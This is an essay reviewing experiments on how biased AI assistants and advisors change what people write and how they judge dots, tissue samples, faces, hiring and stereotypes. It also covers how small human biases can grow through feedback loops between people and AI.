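For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain to learn how writers get from an assistant's suggestion to the finished text. Each person wrote a post about social media with an assistant biased for or against it, then immediately watched a replay of the session. The interviewer paused the replay at moments such as when a suggestion appeared and asked what the person had been thinking.

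People usually start writing by searching their memory for something to say. The interviewees did this at first, recalling friends they had made online or a spouse's political quarrels. When a suggestion appeared, they turned to reading it. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging a suggestion was easier than coming up with an idea, so many people began to consider whether they agreed with the assistant instead of what they themselves thought about social media.

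Many participants accepted a suggestion if it was well written and did not contradict them, even when they would never have made that point themselves. One person had planned to write mainly about the positives of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After accepting a suggestion, people often shortened it, put it in their own words or added a personal example, while keeping its main idea. Being able to reject or edit anything gave them a sense of control, but the assistant's suggestions still determined which ideas they considered.

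Suggestions could also influence the writing when people rejected them. Two people who disliked the assistant's suggestions wrote counterarguments on the same topic. Under self-perception theory, such writers should move away from the assistant's view because they would see themselves arguing against it.

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them from people who wrote without AI. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as loneliness, addiction, and staying in touch with friends and family.

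The odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were 3.97 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the text they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people who saw no suggestion about loneliness wrote about it, about 50% of those who saw one would do so, or 29% counting only their own typing. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it, almost two of which the writer typed.

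Part of this association probably exists because what people wrote influenced the suggestions they received. The assistant continued each person's text, so someone who had already begun a sentence about loneliness was more likely to receive a suggestion about it. We therefore can't tell from the estimates how much a suggestion increases the chance that someone takes up its topic.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, though it remains uncertain how strong the effect of a single suggestion is.

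The logs also show that suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Under the same trigger rule, suggestions in the control group's sessions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, because those writers resumed typing sooner. From this difference, Bhat and colleagues conclude that people spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions.

All this makes biased scanning more plausible. One interviewee described something very like it, saying that the suggestions had turned their thoughts to the disadvantages and "I started thinking less about the pros". But people often can't tell what influenced them, and watching the replay may have prompted explanations that had not occurred to them at the time. More importantly, the analysis traces ideas from suggestions into text but does not measure attitudes. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal" and propose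 that people may persuade themselves when they elaborate on the AI's ideas. Future experiments would have to test this proposal.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The co-writing experiments have not established why attitudes change. Jakesch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that identifying the mechanism would take further research. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments "were not designed to pinpoint a specific cognitive mechanism", and named dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possibilities.

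A suitable experiment would measure attitudes weeks in advance, then randomly assign people to five groups. One would write alone and another with a biased assistant. A third would only watch a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions appearing at the same moments. A fourth would write with the assistant and then, before the survey, list the arguments an opponent would give. The last would write with the same assistant after being told that it is an unreliable prototype. The table shows how large a shift each explanation predicts for the last three groups, compared with people who use the assistant normally.

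| Explanation | Watching a replay | Listing an opponent's arguments | "Unreliable" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Deference | About the same | About the same | Much smaller |
| Biased scanning | Similar or slightly smaller | Much smaller | About the same |
| Self-perception or dissonance | Little or none | About the same | About the same |

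The results would probably be less clear, because several explanations could be partly right. The "unreliable" label might also make people accept fewer suggestions, so the researchers would have to check whether that group's essays differed from the others.

Self-perception and dissonance share a row because both depend on what a person has written. Greenwald (1975) argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that attitude surveys may never separate them. Two research teams had tried to separate the theories by making students more aware of their original views before the final survey. One team's results favoured self-perception, and the other's favoured dissonance. Greenwald showed that supporters of either theory could have predicted either outcome. For example, awareness of an earlier view might make an inconsistency more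 uncomfortable, but it might also make the view harder to give up.

Greenwald thought physical measurements might be more informative, so the experiment could record signs of stress, such as sweating, while people write. Dissonance theory predicts stress followed by a shift in attitude among people who had disagreed with the assistant's view but wrote in favour of it. Self-perception theory predicts a shift without stress, mainly among people who had no firm opinion.

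Such an experiment would need many participants because it compares one shift with another. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations takes four times as many people as detecting one of 0.20. Even if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the experiment would need about 720 people per group, or 3,600 across all five groups, based on the figures that Jordan and colleagues cite.

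## Bias that people learn from an AI and carry into their own judgments

The co-writing experiments dealt with attitudes. Questions about facts or perceptions let researchers measure how far a biased AI moves people's answers away from the truth, and whether people still err in the same direction when they have no AI answer.

Suppose a navigation app always underestimates journey times. A driver who trusts its estimate and arrives late has followed its advice. If the driver later plans a trip without the app and still allows too little time, the driver has learned the app's bias.

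Switching off a biased AI stops people from following its advice, but it doesn't undo the bias they have learned from it. The European Union's AI Act requires people to supervise AI in high-impact areas, but supervisors who have learned an AI's bias will tend to approve the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

### A diagnostic AI with one systematic error

In their 2023 experiments, Vicente and Matute asked participants to play doctors looking for a fictitious disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each tissue sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who still couldn't classify five out of six samples correctly after repeating the practice.

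The samples ranged from 80% to 20% dark. The simulated AI was wrong only about those that were 40% dark, which it always labeled positive although they were negative.

In the first experiment, 85 psychology students classified samples with the AI and 84 without it. Those with the AI misclassified about two of the ten 40% samples on average, and those without it fewer than one (d = 0.59). But the AI's label was on the screen throughout, so these errors show only that students followed its advice.

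The second experiment added a test without the AI. After 100 people had classified 60 samples with the AI and 99 had classified 60 alone, everyone classified another 25 alone. In the third experiment, 98 of the 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, and the other 99 did the reverse.

| Share of 40% samples misclassified | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
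| Second experiment: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake after it was taken away. In the second experiment, their error rate roughly halved but was still more than three times that of people who had never used the AI. In the third, it fell only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance.

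Doing the task alone first did not make people less vulnerable to the AI's mistakes, as Vicente and Matute had expected it would. People who had first classified 40 samples successfully by themselves made as many errors with the AI as people who had it from the start.

The third experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so the 33% error rate has to be compared with the 7% rate among people just starting the task. Tiredness or boredom in the second phase is unlikely to explain the difference, because people in the second experiment who never had the AI still got 95% of these samples right after 60 others.

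Using the AI didn't make people careless in general either. In every group and phase, they misclassified at most 5% of any other kind of sample.

People differed widely around these averages. If everyone in the second experiment had had the same 18% chance of misclassifying each of the five 40% samples in the second phase, the standard deviation of their error rates would have been about 17 percentage points. It was 31, so some people must have repeated the AI's mistake many times while many others rarely or never made it.

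### Had people learned a new rule or just stopped looking?

Another possible explanation, which Vicente and Matute discuss, is that participants stopped examining the samples carefully while the AI was labelling them and needed time to start again. Their later errors would then come from inattention rather than from anything they had learned.

If so, the errors should have faded as people got used to working alone. In the third experiment, the researchers split the second phase's ten 40% samples into earlier and later halves and found no significant difference in errors between the two.

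Samples that were exactly half dark and half light provide stronger evidence, because they had no correct answer and participants had never seen the AI label one. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 2.9 of these five samples in the category that the AI had wrongly chosen for the 40% samples, while people who had never used it put 2.2 there (d = 0.37). In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 for people who had already used the AI and 2.7 for people who had not yet used it (d = 0.61). Inattention alone would give people no reason to prefer one category, but if they had come to believe that fairly light samples can be positive, they would apply that belief to the new samples too.

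It is less clear what they had learned. They may have come to see the samples differently. They may also have seen the samples accurately but decided that the AI knew something the instructions had left out, or they may have wanted to be consistent with their own earlier answers. All three would count as learned bias but would call for different remedies.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2026, when participants who had not been warned about the AI misclassified 19% of the 40% samples after it was disconnected. All these participants were students or people recruited online, and they diagnosed imaginary patients. Trained doctors might resist an AI's mistakes better, but Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions unintentionally changed how a group of clinicians made decisions.

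### Giving an answer before the AI does

Glickman and Sharot measured learned bias while people were still working with an AI. In their moving-dots experiment, 120 participants watched 100 dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They did this 30 times alone and then 30 times with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage. Another was biased and gave answers 0 to 49 points too high, about 25 on average. The third was noisy, with errors as large on average but in both directions.

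With an algorithm, each round had four steps:

1. The participant estimated the percentage and reported how confident they were.
2. The screen showed this estimate next to a question mark, where the algorithm's answer would later appear.
3. The participant decided how much weight to give to each of the two answers.
4. The algorithm's answer appeared for two seconds.

The joint answer was an average of the participant's and the algorithm's answers, using weights the participant chose. For example, if the participant answered 53, the algorithm answered 73 and the participant gave their own answer a weight of 40%, the joint answer was 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65. Glickman and Sharot calculated people's bias only from the estimates in step 1.

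This order rules out copying, because people gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer. The algorithm could influence an estimate only through its answers to earlier displays. The true percentage varied from 6% to 96%, so the previous answer was a poor guide to the next one. If people's estimates were still too high on average, they had carried something over from earlier displays.

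People's estimates may have risen simply because they had recently seen high numbers, even if they had drawn no conclusion about the dots. The biased algorithm's answers averaged about 75, whereas the true percentages averaged about 50. Glickman and Sharot report that a computational model of learning supports their interpretation. But they did not test people again without the algorithm, so this experiment can't show whether the bias would have lasted once people stopped seeing the high numbers. The tissue experiments included such a test.

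### How much of the AI's bias did people learn?

Before working with any algorithm, participants overestimated by an average of 0.62 points, which is not reliably different from zero. With the biased algorithm, this rose to 2.66 points (d = 0.28). The share of the algorithm's bias that people learned was therefore

(2.66 − 0.62) / 24.96 = 2.04 / 24.96 ≈ 8%

Their bias was 1.26 points with the accurate algorithm and 1.15 with the noisy one. Neither differed reliably from the starting level. The share is about 6% when the biased algorithm is compared with the accurate one instead of with the starting level.

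The noisy algorithm's errors were as large as the biased algorithm's, but they cancelled out and left people with no bias. People did learn a bias from the biased algorithm, whose errors consistently went in one direction.

Thirty rounds is a short time to learn anything. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for five blocks of 30 rounds. Their bias averaged 5.03 points (d = 0.72), which is 5.03 / 24.96, or about 20% of the algorithm's bias. The confidence interval runs from 3.14 to 6.98 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 28%. (This treats 5.03 as the increase over people's starting level. If it is their total bias and they started near 0.6, the share is closer to 18%.)

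Their bias also grew by about one point per block. If the rise was steady, an average of 5 points would mean about 3 points in the first block and 7 in the last. The bias must stop growing at some point, but five blocks are too few to tell when. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people's first answers also moved further towards the AI's bias over time.

### Accurate AI and unnoticed influence

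People also learned from the accurate algorithm. The average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, or about 10%. In a second follow-up, 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks improved by 3.55 points. Again, they made these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer.

The biased algorithm, by contrast, did not noticeably change the size of people's errors, which averaged 14.7 points. A two-point bias makes little difference to someone whose estimates are typically off by 15 points in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bias adds less than 0.2 points to their average size. A check of individual accuracy could easily miss it. But if an organisation averages the estimates of 100 people, most of the random error cancels out and the shared bias remains.

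At the end of the experiment, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. According to Glickman and Sharot, the two had equal influence, so participants underestimated the effect of the biased one.

The claim of equal influence is shaky because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. One of the researchers' two methods divides the change in people's bias by their initial bias. Since initial bias was close to zero on average, small differences in it can change the result a lot. The other method, which compares each person's results across the three algorithms, avoids this problem but still puts two different quantities on one scale.

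A simpler comparison also suggests that people were unaware of the influence. They said the biased algorithm had influenced them about as much as the noisy one, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates in one direction.

### Pictures of financial managers

Questions about dots and tissue samples have correct answers, and few people have feelings about them. Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment, using images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used AI system that creates pictures from text descriptions. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men, though men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States.

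The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to see these pictures and 50 to see fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Everyone first looked at 100 sets of six faces and chose the person in each set they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Each set had a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Participants then saw their assigned pictures on 100 screens, three per screen for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the first task.

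| Share of choices that were White men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures of financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

Choices of White men rose by 5.8 percentage points in one group and fell by 1.1 in the other, a difference of about 7 points (d = 0.46). With only 50 people in each group, the confidence interval for this difference is wide, from 1 to 13 points. More than half of the 5.8-point increase came from a drop in choices of Asian women, from 20.2% to 17.1%. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave the same result.

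Copying can't explain this result either, because Stable Diffusion never answered the question participants were asked, and the faces they chose from were photographs of real people. This experiment is the closest of these to everyday life, because people often glance at AI-generated pictures without asking for advice.

The control group saw fractals instead of financial managers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing too many White men. A better control group would have seen pictures that matched the real mix in the profession. Participants could also have guessed the purpose fairly easily, because the researchers told them that the pictures showed financial managers and then repeated the question about who looked like one. This makes a demand effect more plausible here than in the experiment with dots.

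The choices moved towards the mix in the AI's pictures and away from the actual make-up of the profession. The 38.2% is not an error rate, however, because the task has no definite correct answer.

### Stereotypes with the AI's advice on the screen

Two larger studies from 2025 found much stronger effects on social judgments, but they measured something different. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at the faces of 24 young White men and women and chose traits that matched their first impressions. They then did the same for 24 new faces, this time with recommendations from what they believed was a face-analysing AI.

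Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. Allan and colleagues measured stereotyping as the difference between the average score of the traits participants chose for men and the average score of those they chose for women. In two of the experiments, the researchers highlighted two of six traits as the AI's recommendation. In the other two, OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 wrote a description of about 30 words for each face, based on three traits the researchers gave it.

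All the groups stereotyped somewhat before they received advice. They stereotyped more after advice that fitted the stereotypes, while advice that contradicted them reversed the pattern, so that people chose more typically male traits for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the stereotyping in one experiment, but some stereotyping remained in another, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom to word the traits.

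Allan and colleagues also calculated how much of the AI's bias passed to people. In the second experiment, participants' stereotyping was 46% as strong as the AI's when the advice fitted the stereotypes, and 29% as strong when it contradicted them. The researchers conclude that advice that challenges stereotypes is less persuasive.

However, this measure includes the stereotyping that people would have shown anyway. Suppose the AI leans by 1 point, people lean by 0.1 in the stereotypical direction on their own, and advice of either kind moves them by 0.4. They end up at 0.5, or 50% of the AI's lean, after advice that fits the stereotypes, and at 0.3 in the other direction, or 30%, after advice that contradicts them. Both kinds of advice are equally persuasive, but the second looks much weaker on this measure. Since the two groups in the second experiment began with almost the same level of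 stereotyping, averaging their percentages removes this distortion and suggests that the advice moved people by about 38% of the AI's lean.

That share is large compared with the 8% to 20% in the experiments with dots, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. It also measures whether people followed advice, since the recommendations stayed on the screen while they chose traits. The study didn't test them afterwards without the AI, so it can't show whether they would have judged the next stranger any differently on their own.

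### Hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), studied advice on hiring. Their analysis covers 528 people, who chose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and identify inattentive participants. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group, because three places can't be divided equally between two groups.

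Each participant made one selection without AI and then three with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The table shows their estimates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
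| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly and departed only slightly from the severely biased one. The results for low-status jobs were similar.

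These figures are much higher than the error rates of 35% to 37% in the tissue experiments, partly because the four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could accept the AI's choices without picking anyone worse. In the tissue experiments, participants had to ignore visible evidence to follow the AI's mistake.

The hiring experiment can't show whether people learned the AI's bias, because they made their only selection without AI before seeing any biased recommendations. Some participants received neutral recommendations after biased ones, but following the neutral advice would have hidden any bias they had learned. A final selection without AI would have tested for it.

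Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations, before they chose candidates. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%. The paper provides weaker support for this, because the effect of task order depended on the status of the job and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

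### When is it reasonable to learn from an AI?

Glickman and Sharot argue that learning an AI's bias can be perfectly rational if people have reason to think the AI's judgment is better than their own. AI systems also tend to be less noisy than people, so any pattern in their answers is easier to pick up.

In the experiment with dots, the algorithm's answers were the only feedback people received. If someone keeps answering around 50 and the algorithm keeps answering around 75, at least one of them is biased. A sensible person would consider that they might be the biased one and adjust their answers somewhat.

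How much they should adjust depends on how biased they think each side could be. Let D be the average gap between the algorithm's answers and the person's own. Let H be the standard deviation that describes the person's uncertainty about their own bias, and A the same for the algorithm's bias. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve centred on zero and are independent, and enough rounds have passed for random scatter to average out, then the best correction is

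Correction = D × H² / (H² + A²)

For example, someone might think that their own bias is typically about 5 points and the algorithm's about 10. If the algorithm's estimates are 25 points higher than theirs, they should raise their own by 25 × 5² / (5² + 10²) = 5 points. People learned about this much in the longer experiment with dots. They probably didn't calculate it, but we would expect people who trusted the algorithm considerably less than themselves to learn about a fifth of its bias. Adjusting in the same way made people more accurate when the algorithm was right.

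The argument is weaker for the tissue samples, because participants knew the rule and could check the AI's labels against what they saw. In the second experiment, people without the AI classified almost 99% of the first 60 samples correctly, compared with 83% for the AI. On the 40% samples, they were right 94% of the time and the AI was never right. Even someone with good reason to trust the AI overall should have trusted it less on samples where its labels visibly contradicted the rule.

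In the second experiment, 58% of participants who used the AI said they noticed that it made mistakes, as did 81% of all participants in the third. Vicente and Matute suggest that people probably settled on a general policy of following the AI or not, instead of judging each recommendation separately. This saves effort and works well when the AI's mistakes are rare and random, but when the error is systematic, people who follow the AI accept the same mistake every time.

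Trust in the AI may also have contributed. In the first two experiments, people who rated the AI as more accurate tended to repeat more of its errors (correlations of about 0.6). But they gave these ratings afterwards, so they may have rated the AI highly because they had agreed with it. There was no such correlation in the third experiment.

An AI's output can also be poor evidence for the question people use it to answer. Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers depend on what was in the training data and how the developers filtered it, so they are weak evidence of who holds these jobs. People could reasonably conclude from the pictures that most financial managers are White men only if the pictures were a random sample of financial managers.

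Finally, the formula assumes that the AI's bias is independent of the person's own. This fails when the AI learns from the judgments of people who share the person's bias. Its answers will then seem to confirm what the person already believes, even though they partly reproduce that same bias.

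## How small biases grow between people and AI

Many AI systems learn from human judgments, such as doctors' diagnoses or managers' hiring decisions, which may already be biased. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) describes how this could create a feedback loop. A hiring system learns from past decisions, its recommendations influence new ones, and the new decisions become training data for the next system.

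Glickman and Sharot tested parts of such a loop on people. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI trained on slightly biased human answers becomes more biased than the people who gave them.
2. People who work with this AI learn some of its bias.
3. They learn more bias from it than they would from other people.

If the people who have learned the bias then provide the answers used to train the next AI, the bias could grow with each round. Amplification means this growth, whether the bias passes from people to an AI or from an AI to people. Comparing the AI's influence with that of other people matters because people have always picked up biases from each other. If they picked up just as much bias from other people as from AI, AI would add little to the problem.

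### A network that exaggerates people's bias

In the faces task, people decide whether 12 faces look more sad or more happy on average. Glickman and Sharot took the faces from earlier research, where each was made by blending a sad and a happy photograph of the same person to varying degrees. For each set of 12, they made a mirror version in which every face was as happy as the original had been sad, so exactly half the sets were more sad.

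Fifty people judged 100 arrays each and called 53.1% of them sad, a bias of about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 6). More than half of this bias came from the first quarter of the task. People called 56.7% of the arrays sad in that quarter and 51.9% later, so practice alone seems to have removed much of the bias.

The researchers then used these 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition software. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad than happy, and it classified 65.3% as more sad. Its bias of about 15 points was five times as large as people's. When they trained the network on the correct answers instead, it got 96% of the new arrays right and had a bias of 1 point. So the 15-point bias came from people's answers, not from the pictures or the network's design.

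The network was also slightly more accurate than the people, with 66% of its answers correct compared with their 63%. These figures imply that it recognised about 81% of the sad arrays, compared with 66% for people, but mistook about 49% of the happy ones for sad, compared with 40% for people.

### How noise turns 3 points into 15

Training rewards a network for matching the answers it learns from. Suppose 53% of those answers are "sad", assigned at random regardless of the face. A network that labels a random 53% of faces "sad" would match about 50% of the answers (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47), while one that labels every face "sad" would match 53%. Labeling every face "sad" is therefore the most accurate strategy, and it turns a 3-point bias into a 50-point bias.

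People's answers vary, but a network that learns the most common answer for each kind of array can turn their small bias into a larger one. In a hypothetical set of 100 arrays, 40 are clearly sad, 40 are clearly happy and 20 are hard to tell. People call the clearly sad arrays sad 90% of the time, the clearly happy ones 10% of the time and the difficult ones 65% of the time. Altogether they give 36 + 4 + 13 = 53 "sad" answers, 3 more than an even split. The network calls all 40 clearly sad arrays and all 20 difficult ones sad. It gives 60 "sad" answers, so its bias is 10 points, compared with 3 for people.

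If this explanation is right, the same 3-point bias should grow more when the answers contain more noise. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of answers.

| Answers used for training | Correct answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
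| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The results fit the explanation well. The network reproduced the bias without enlarging it when there was almost no noise, and it classified every array as sad when there was only noise.

This can happen without a neural network. In the example above, a panel of people who decided each array by majority vote would also call all 20 difficult arrays sad and end up with the same 10-point bias. An AI can also learn from noisy answers without amplifying their bias. A network could report how likely people are to call each array sad, and if its estimates were right, they would average 53%. The bias grows when the system instead labels an array "sad" because 65% of people would call it sad.

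Other kinds of AI probably also become more biased than the people they learn from. The 2026 essay *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* reports that studies typically find larger biases in language models' output than in their training data or the people who produced it. Noise may not be the cause in every case. Some of the models' biases, such as their preference for text written by language models, may not come from people's answers at all.

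### How much of the network's bias people learned

Another 50 people judged 150 arrays on their own and then 300 with the network's help. When the network's answer differed from their first one, they changed their answer 33% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed their own only 4% of the time.

Their first answers, which measure learned bias, shifted too. On their own, people had called 49.9% of the arrays sad. With the network, this rose to an average of 56.3% (d = 0.84), climbing gradually from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

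On average, people therefore learned about 42% (6.4 / 15.3) of the network's bias, and about 75% by the last block. In the experiment with moving dots they learned only 8% to 20%, perhaps because they had more reason to doubt estimates that were 25 points too high.

The experiment can't show whether people came to see the faces as sadder or became readier to answer "sad" when unsure. It also ended while the bias was still rising and didn't test people again without the network. Vicente and Matute did run such a test with tissue samples and found learned bias.

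### The same chain with people instead of a network

For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. They showed 50 participants 100 arrays, each with an answer from someone in the original group, and kept a running count of "sad" and "happy" answers on the screen. As an attention check, they sometimes asked participants to repeat the answer they had just seen, and excluded 14 who often got this wrong. The rest then judged ten new arrays alone. They called 54.8% of the arrays sad, which was not reliably different from the original group's 53.1% and was well below the network's 65%.

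Another 50 people did the same task but saw answers from other participants instead of the network. When they disagreed with the other person, they changed their answer only 11% of the time. They called 51.5% of arrays sad before seeing the other answer, compared with 50.6% when they had worked alone, and this share did not rise over time. Because both groups judged the same number of arrays, boredom or tiredness is also unlikely to have caused the rise among people who worked with the network.

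However, these people had a much smaller bias to learn from. The human answers leaned towards "sad" by 4.8 points, compared with about 15 for the network. If people had learned 42% of this bias too, their own bias would have grown by 2 points. Glickman and Sharot measured an increase of 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from −1 to 3. People might therefore learn bias from each other as readily as from an AI, and the experiment may have been too small to show it.

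### The AI's answers or the name "AI"?

People who worked with the network saw answers that were more biased, and they also knew the answers came from an AI. To separate these two influences, Glickman and Sharot recruited two more groups of 50. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant, and the other saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. The table gives their results and adds a calculation of the increase in each group's bias as a share of the bias in the answers they saw.

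| Who gave the answers | Who people thought gave them | Answers changed after disagreement | Increase in learned bias | Share of the bias learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points | 42% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points | 25% |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points | 52% |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 points | 18% |

How often people followed the advice depended mostly on whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. They changed about a third of their answers when they thought an AI disagreed with them, even if the advice really came from people. When they thought a person disagreed, they changed only 11% to 17%.

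Learned bias depended more on the answers people saw than on whether they believed the answers came from an AI. It rose by an average of 5.1 points in the two groups that saw the network's answers and 1.7 points in the two that saw human answers, a difference of about 3.5. Believing that the answers came from an AI made a difference of about 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant over the whole task but grew significantly from block to block.

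A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column, is that the network's answers had a larger effect only because they were about three times as biased as the human ones. People learned roughly half of the bias when they thought the answers came from an AI and roughly a fifth when they thought they came from a person, regardless of the actual source. Glickman and Sharot also think that people learn faster from an AI because its answers are less noisy. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because the network's answers were both more biased and less noisy than the human ones. Showing people a selection of human answers that were 65% "sad" would have been a better test.

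These shares are very uncertain, especially for human answers. For people who thought the human answers came from an AI, the confidence interval runs from 1 to 5 points, or about 20% to 100% of the bias. The researchers also recruited the two extra groups for follow-up runs, so participants may not have been randomly assigned to groups. Comparing each person with their own baseline reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

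### Does the bias keep growing?

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their experiment followed the bias through only one cycle, from people to a network and then to other people. They do not report training a second network on the answers of the people biased by the first.

The experiment also doesn't quite show people's existing bias growing, because the people who worked with the network had almost no bias left when they began working with it. They had called 52.2% of arrays sad in the first block of practice but only 49.2% after that. Working with the network then gave them a new bias in the same direction as the old one. This new bias ended up larger than that of the original 50 people but smaller than the network's.

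For the bias to keep growing, each trip round the loop has to return more than it received. If a network multiplies people's bias by a and people learn a share s of the result, the bias grows when

a × s > 1

In the faces experiment, a was about 5 and s about 0.42, so the product was 2.1 and the bias roughly doubled. If the network were the same but s were 8% to 20%, as in the moving-dots experiment, the product would be between 0.4 and 1.0, too low for the bias to keep growing. A loop could still leave people somewhat more biased. For example, if people in every round had 3 points of bias of their own and added 0.4 times the previous group's bias, their bias would level off at 5 points.

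If the cycle in the faces result were repeated, the multipliers would probably change, because the amplification comes from noise. If they stayed the same, a second network would have a bias of 32 points, the people who worked with it would have a bias of about 13, and a third network would call every array sad. But suppose that people in the earlier example learn to call the difficult arrays sad 95% of the time instead of 65%. They now give 36 + 4 + 19 = 59 "sad" answers. People's most common answer to each kind of array has not changed, so the next network will still call the same 60 arrays sad, and the bias will barely grow.

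The bias would grow further if people became more likely to call every array sad, including slightly happy ones. Most people would then call some of the slightly happy arrays sad, and the next network would do the same. To predict the result of a second round, we would need to know which arrays people had changed their minds about, and we can't learn that from an average such as 56.3%.

People might also stop trusting an AI once its bias becomes obvious. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites hiring experiments in which participants resisted only extreme bias, though in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues they resisted even that only slightly. The essay concludes that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, since they never trained a new model on participants' choices.

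The same loop could also make people less biased. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgments of moving dots, and Allan and colleagues reversed people's gender stereotypes by giving them advice that contradicted those stereotypes. A developer who removed the bias from one generation of a model might therefore get better training data for the next.

### Models that learn from people they have influenced

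A full test would train a model on people's answers, let other people work with it, train a new model on those people's answers, and repeat this several times. No published experiment appears to have done this with a biased AI. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) came fairly close, but it studied the quality of people's answers rather than their bias.

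They start with a company that can't check whether its experts are right, so it trains each new model to copy the answers the experts gave with help from the previous model. If the experts improve on a model's suggestions, the next model will be better, but if they make the suggestions worse, quality will fall with each new model. In both cases, quality eventually stops changing because the experts no longer make the model's answers better or worse. The company can't tell whether theLEVEL it has reached is good, because it only compares the model with its experts.

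Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people a packing puzzle to see which way such a process might go. Each of the 18 items had a weight and a value, and participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable selection they could within a weight limit. Some received recommendations from one of six models, whose solutions reached 72% to 92% of the best possible value.

People working alone reached 90.9%. People using the weakest model reached 89.4%, compared with 72% for the model itself, and those using the strongest reached 92.6%. If a company started with the weakest model and its next model copied people's solutions perfectly, that next model would reach 89.4%. Sühr and colleagues estimate that later models would keep improving up to about 92%, at which point people would add almost nothing to the model's performance.

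This is encouraging, but people doing the puzzle could see whether the recommended solution was better than their own, because the screen showed the value of both. Some still submitted the worse one. In the faces task, people had no way to check the average emotion of 12 faces that had just disappeared. The estimate also assumes that each new model copies people exactly, whereas the network in the faces experiment exaggerated their bias.

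Sühr and colleagues also did not create a full feedback loop between people and AI. They trained all six models on the best solutions instead of people's answers, because training on people's answers would have required successive rounds of experiments.

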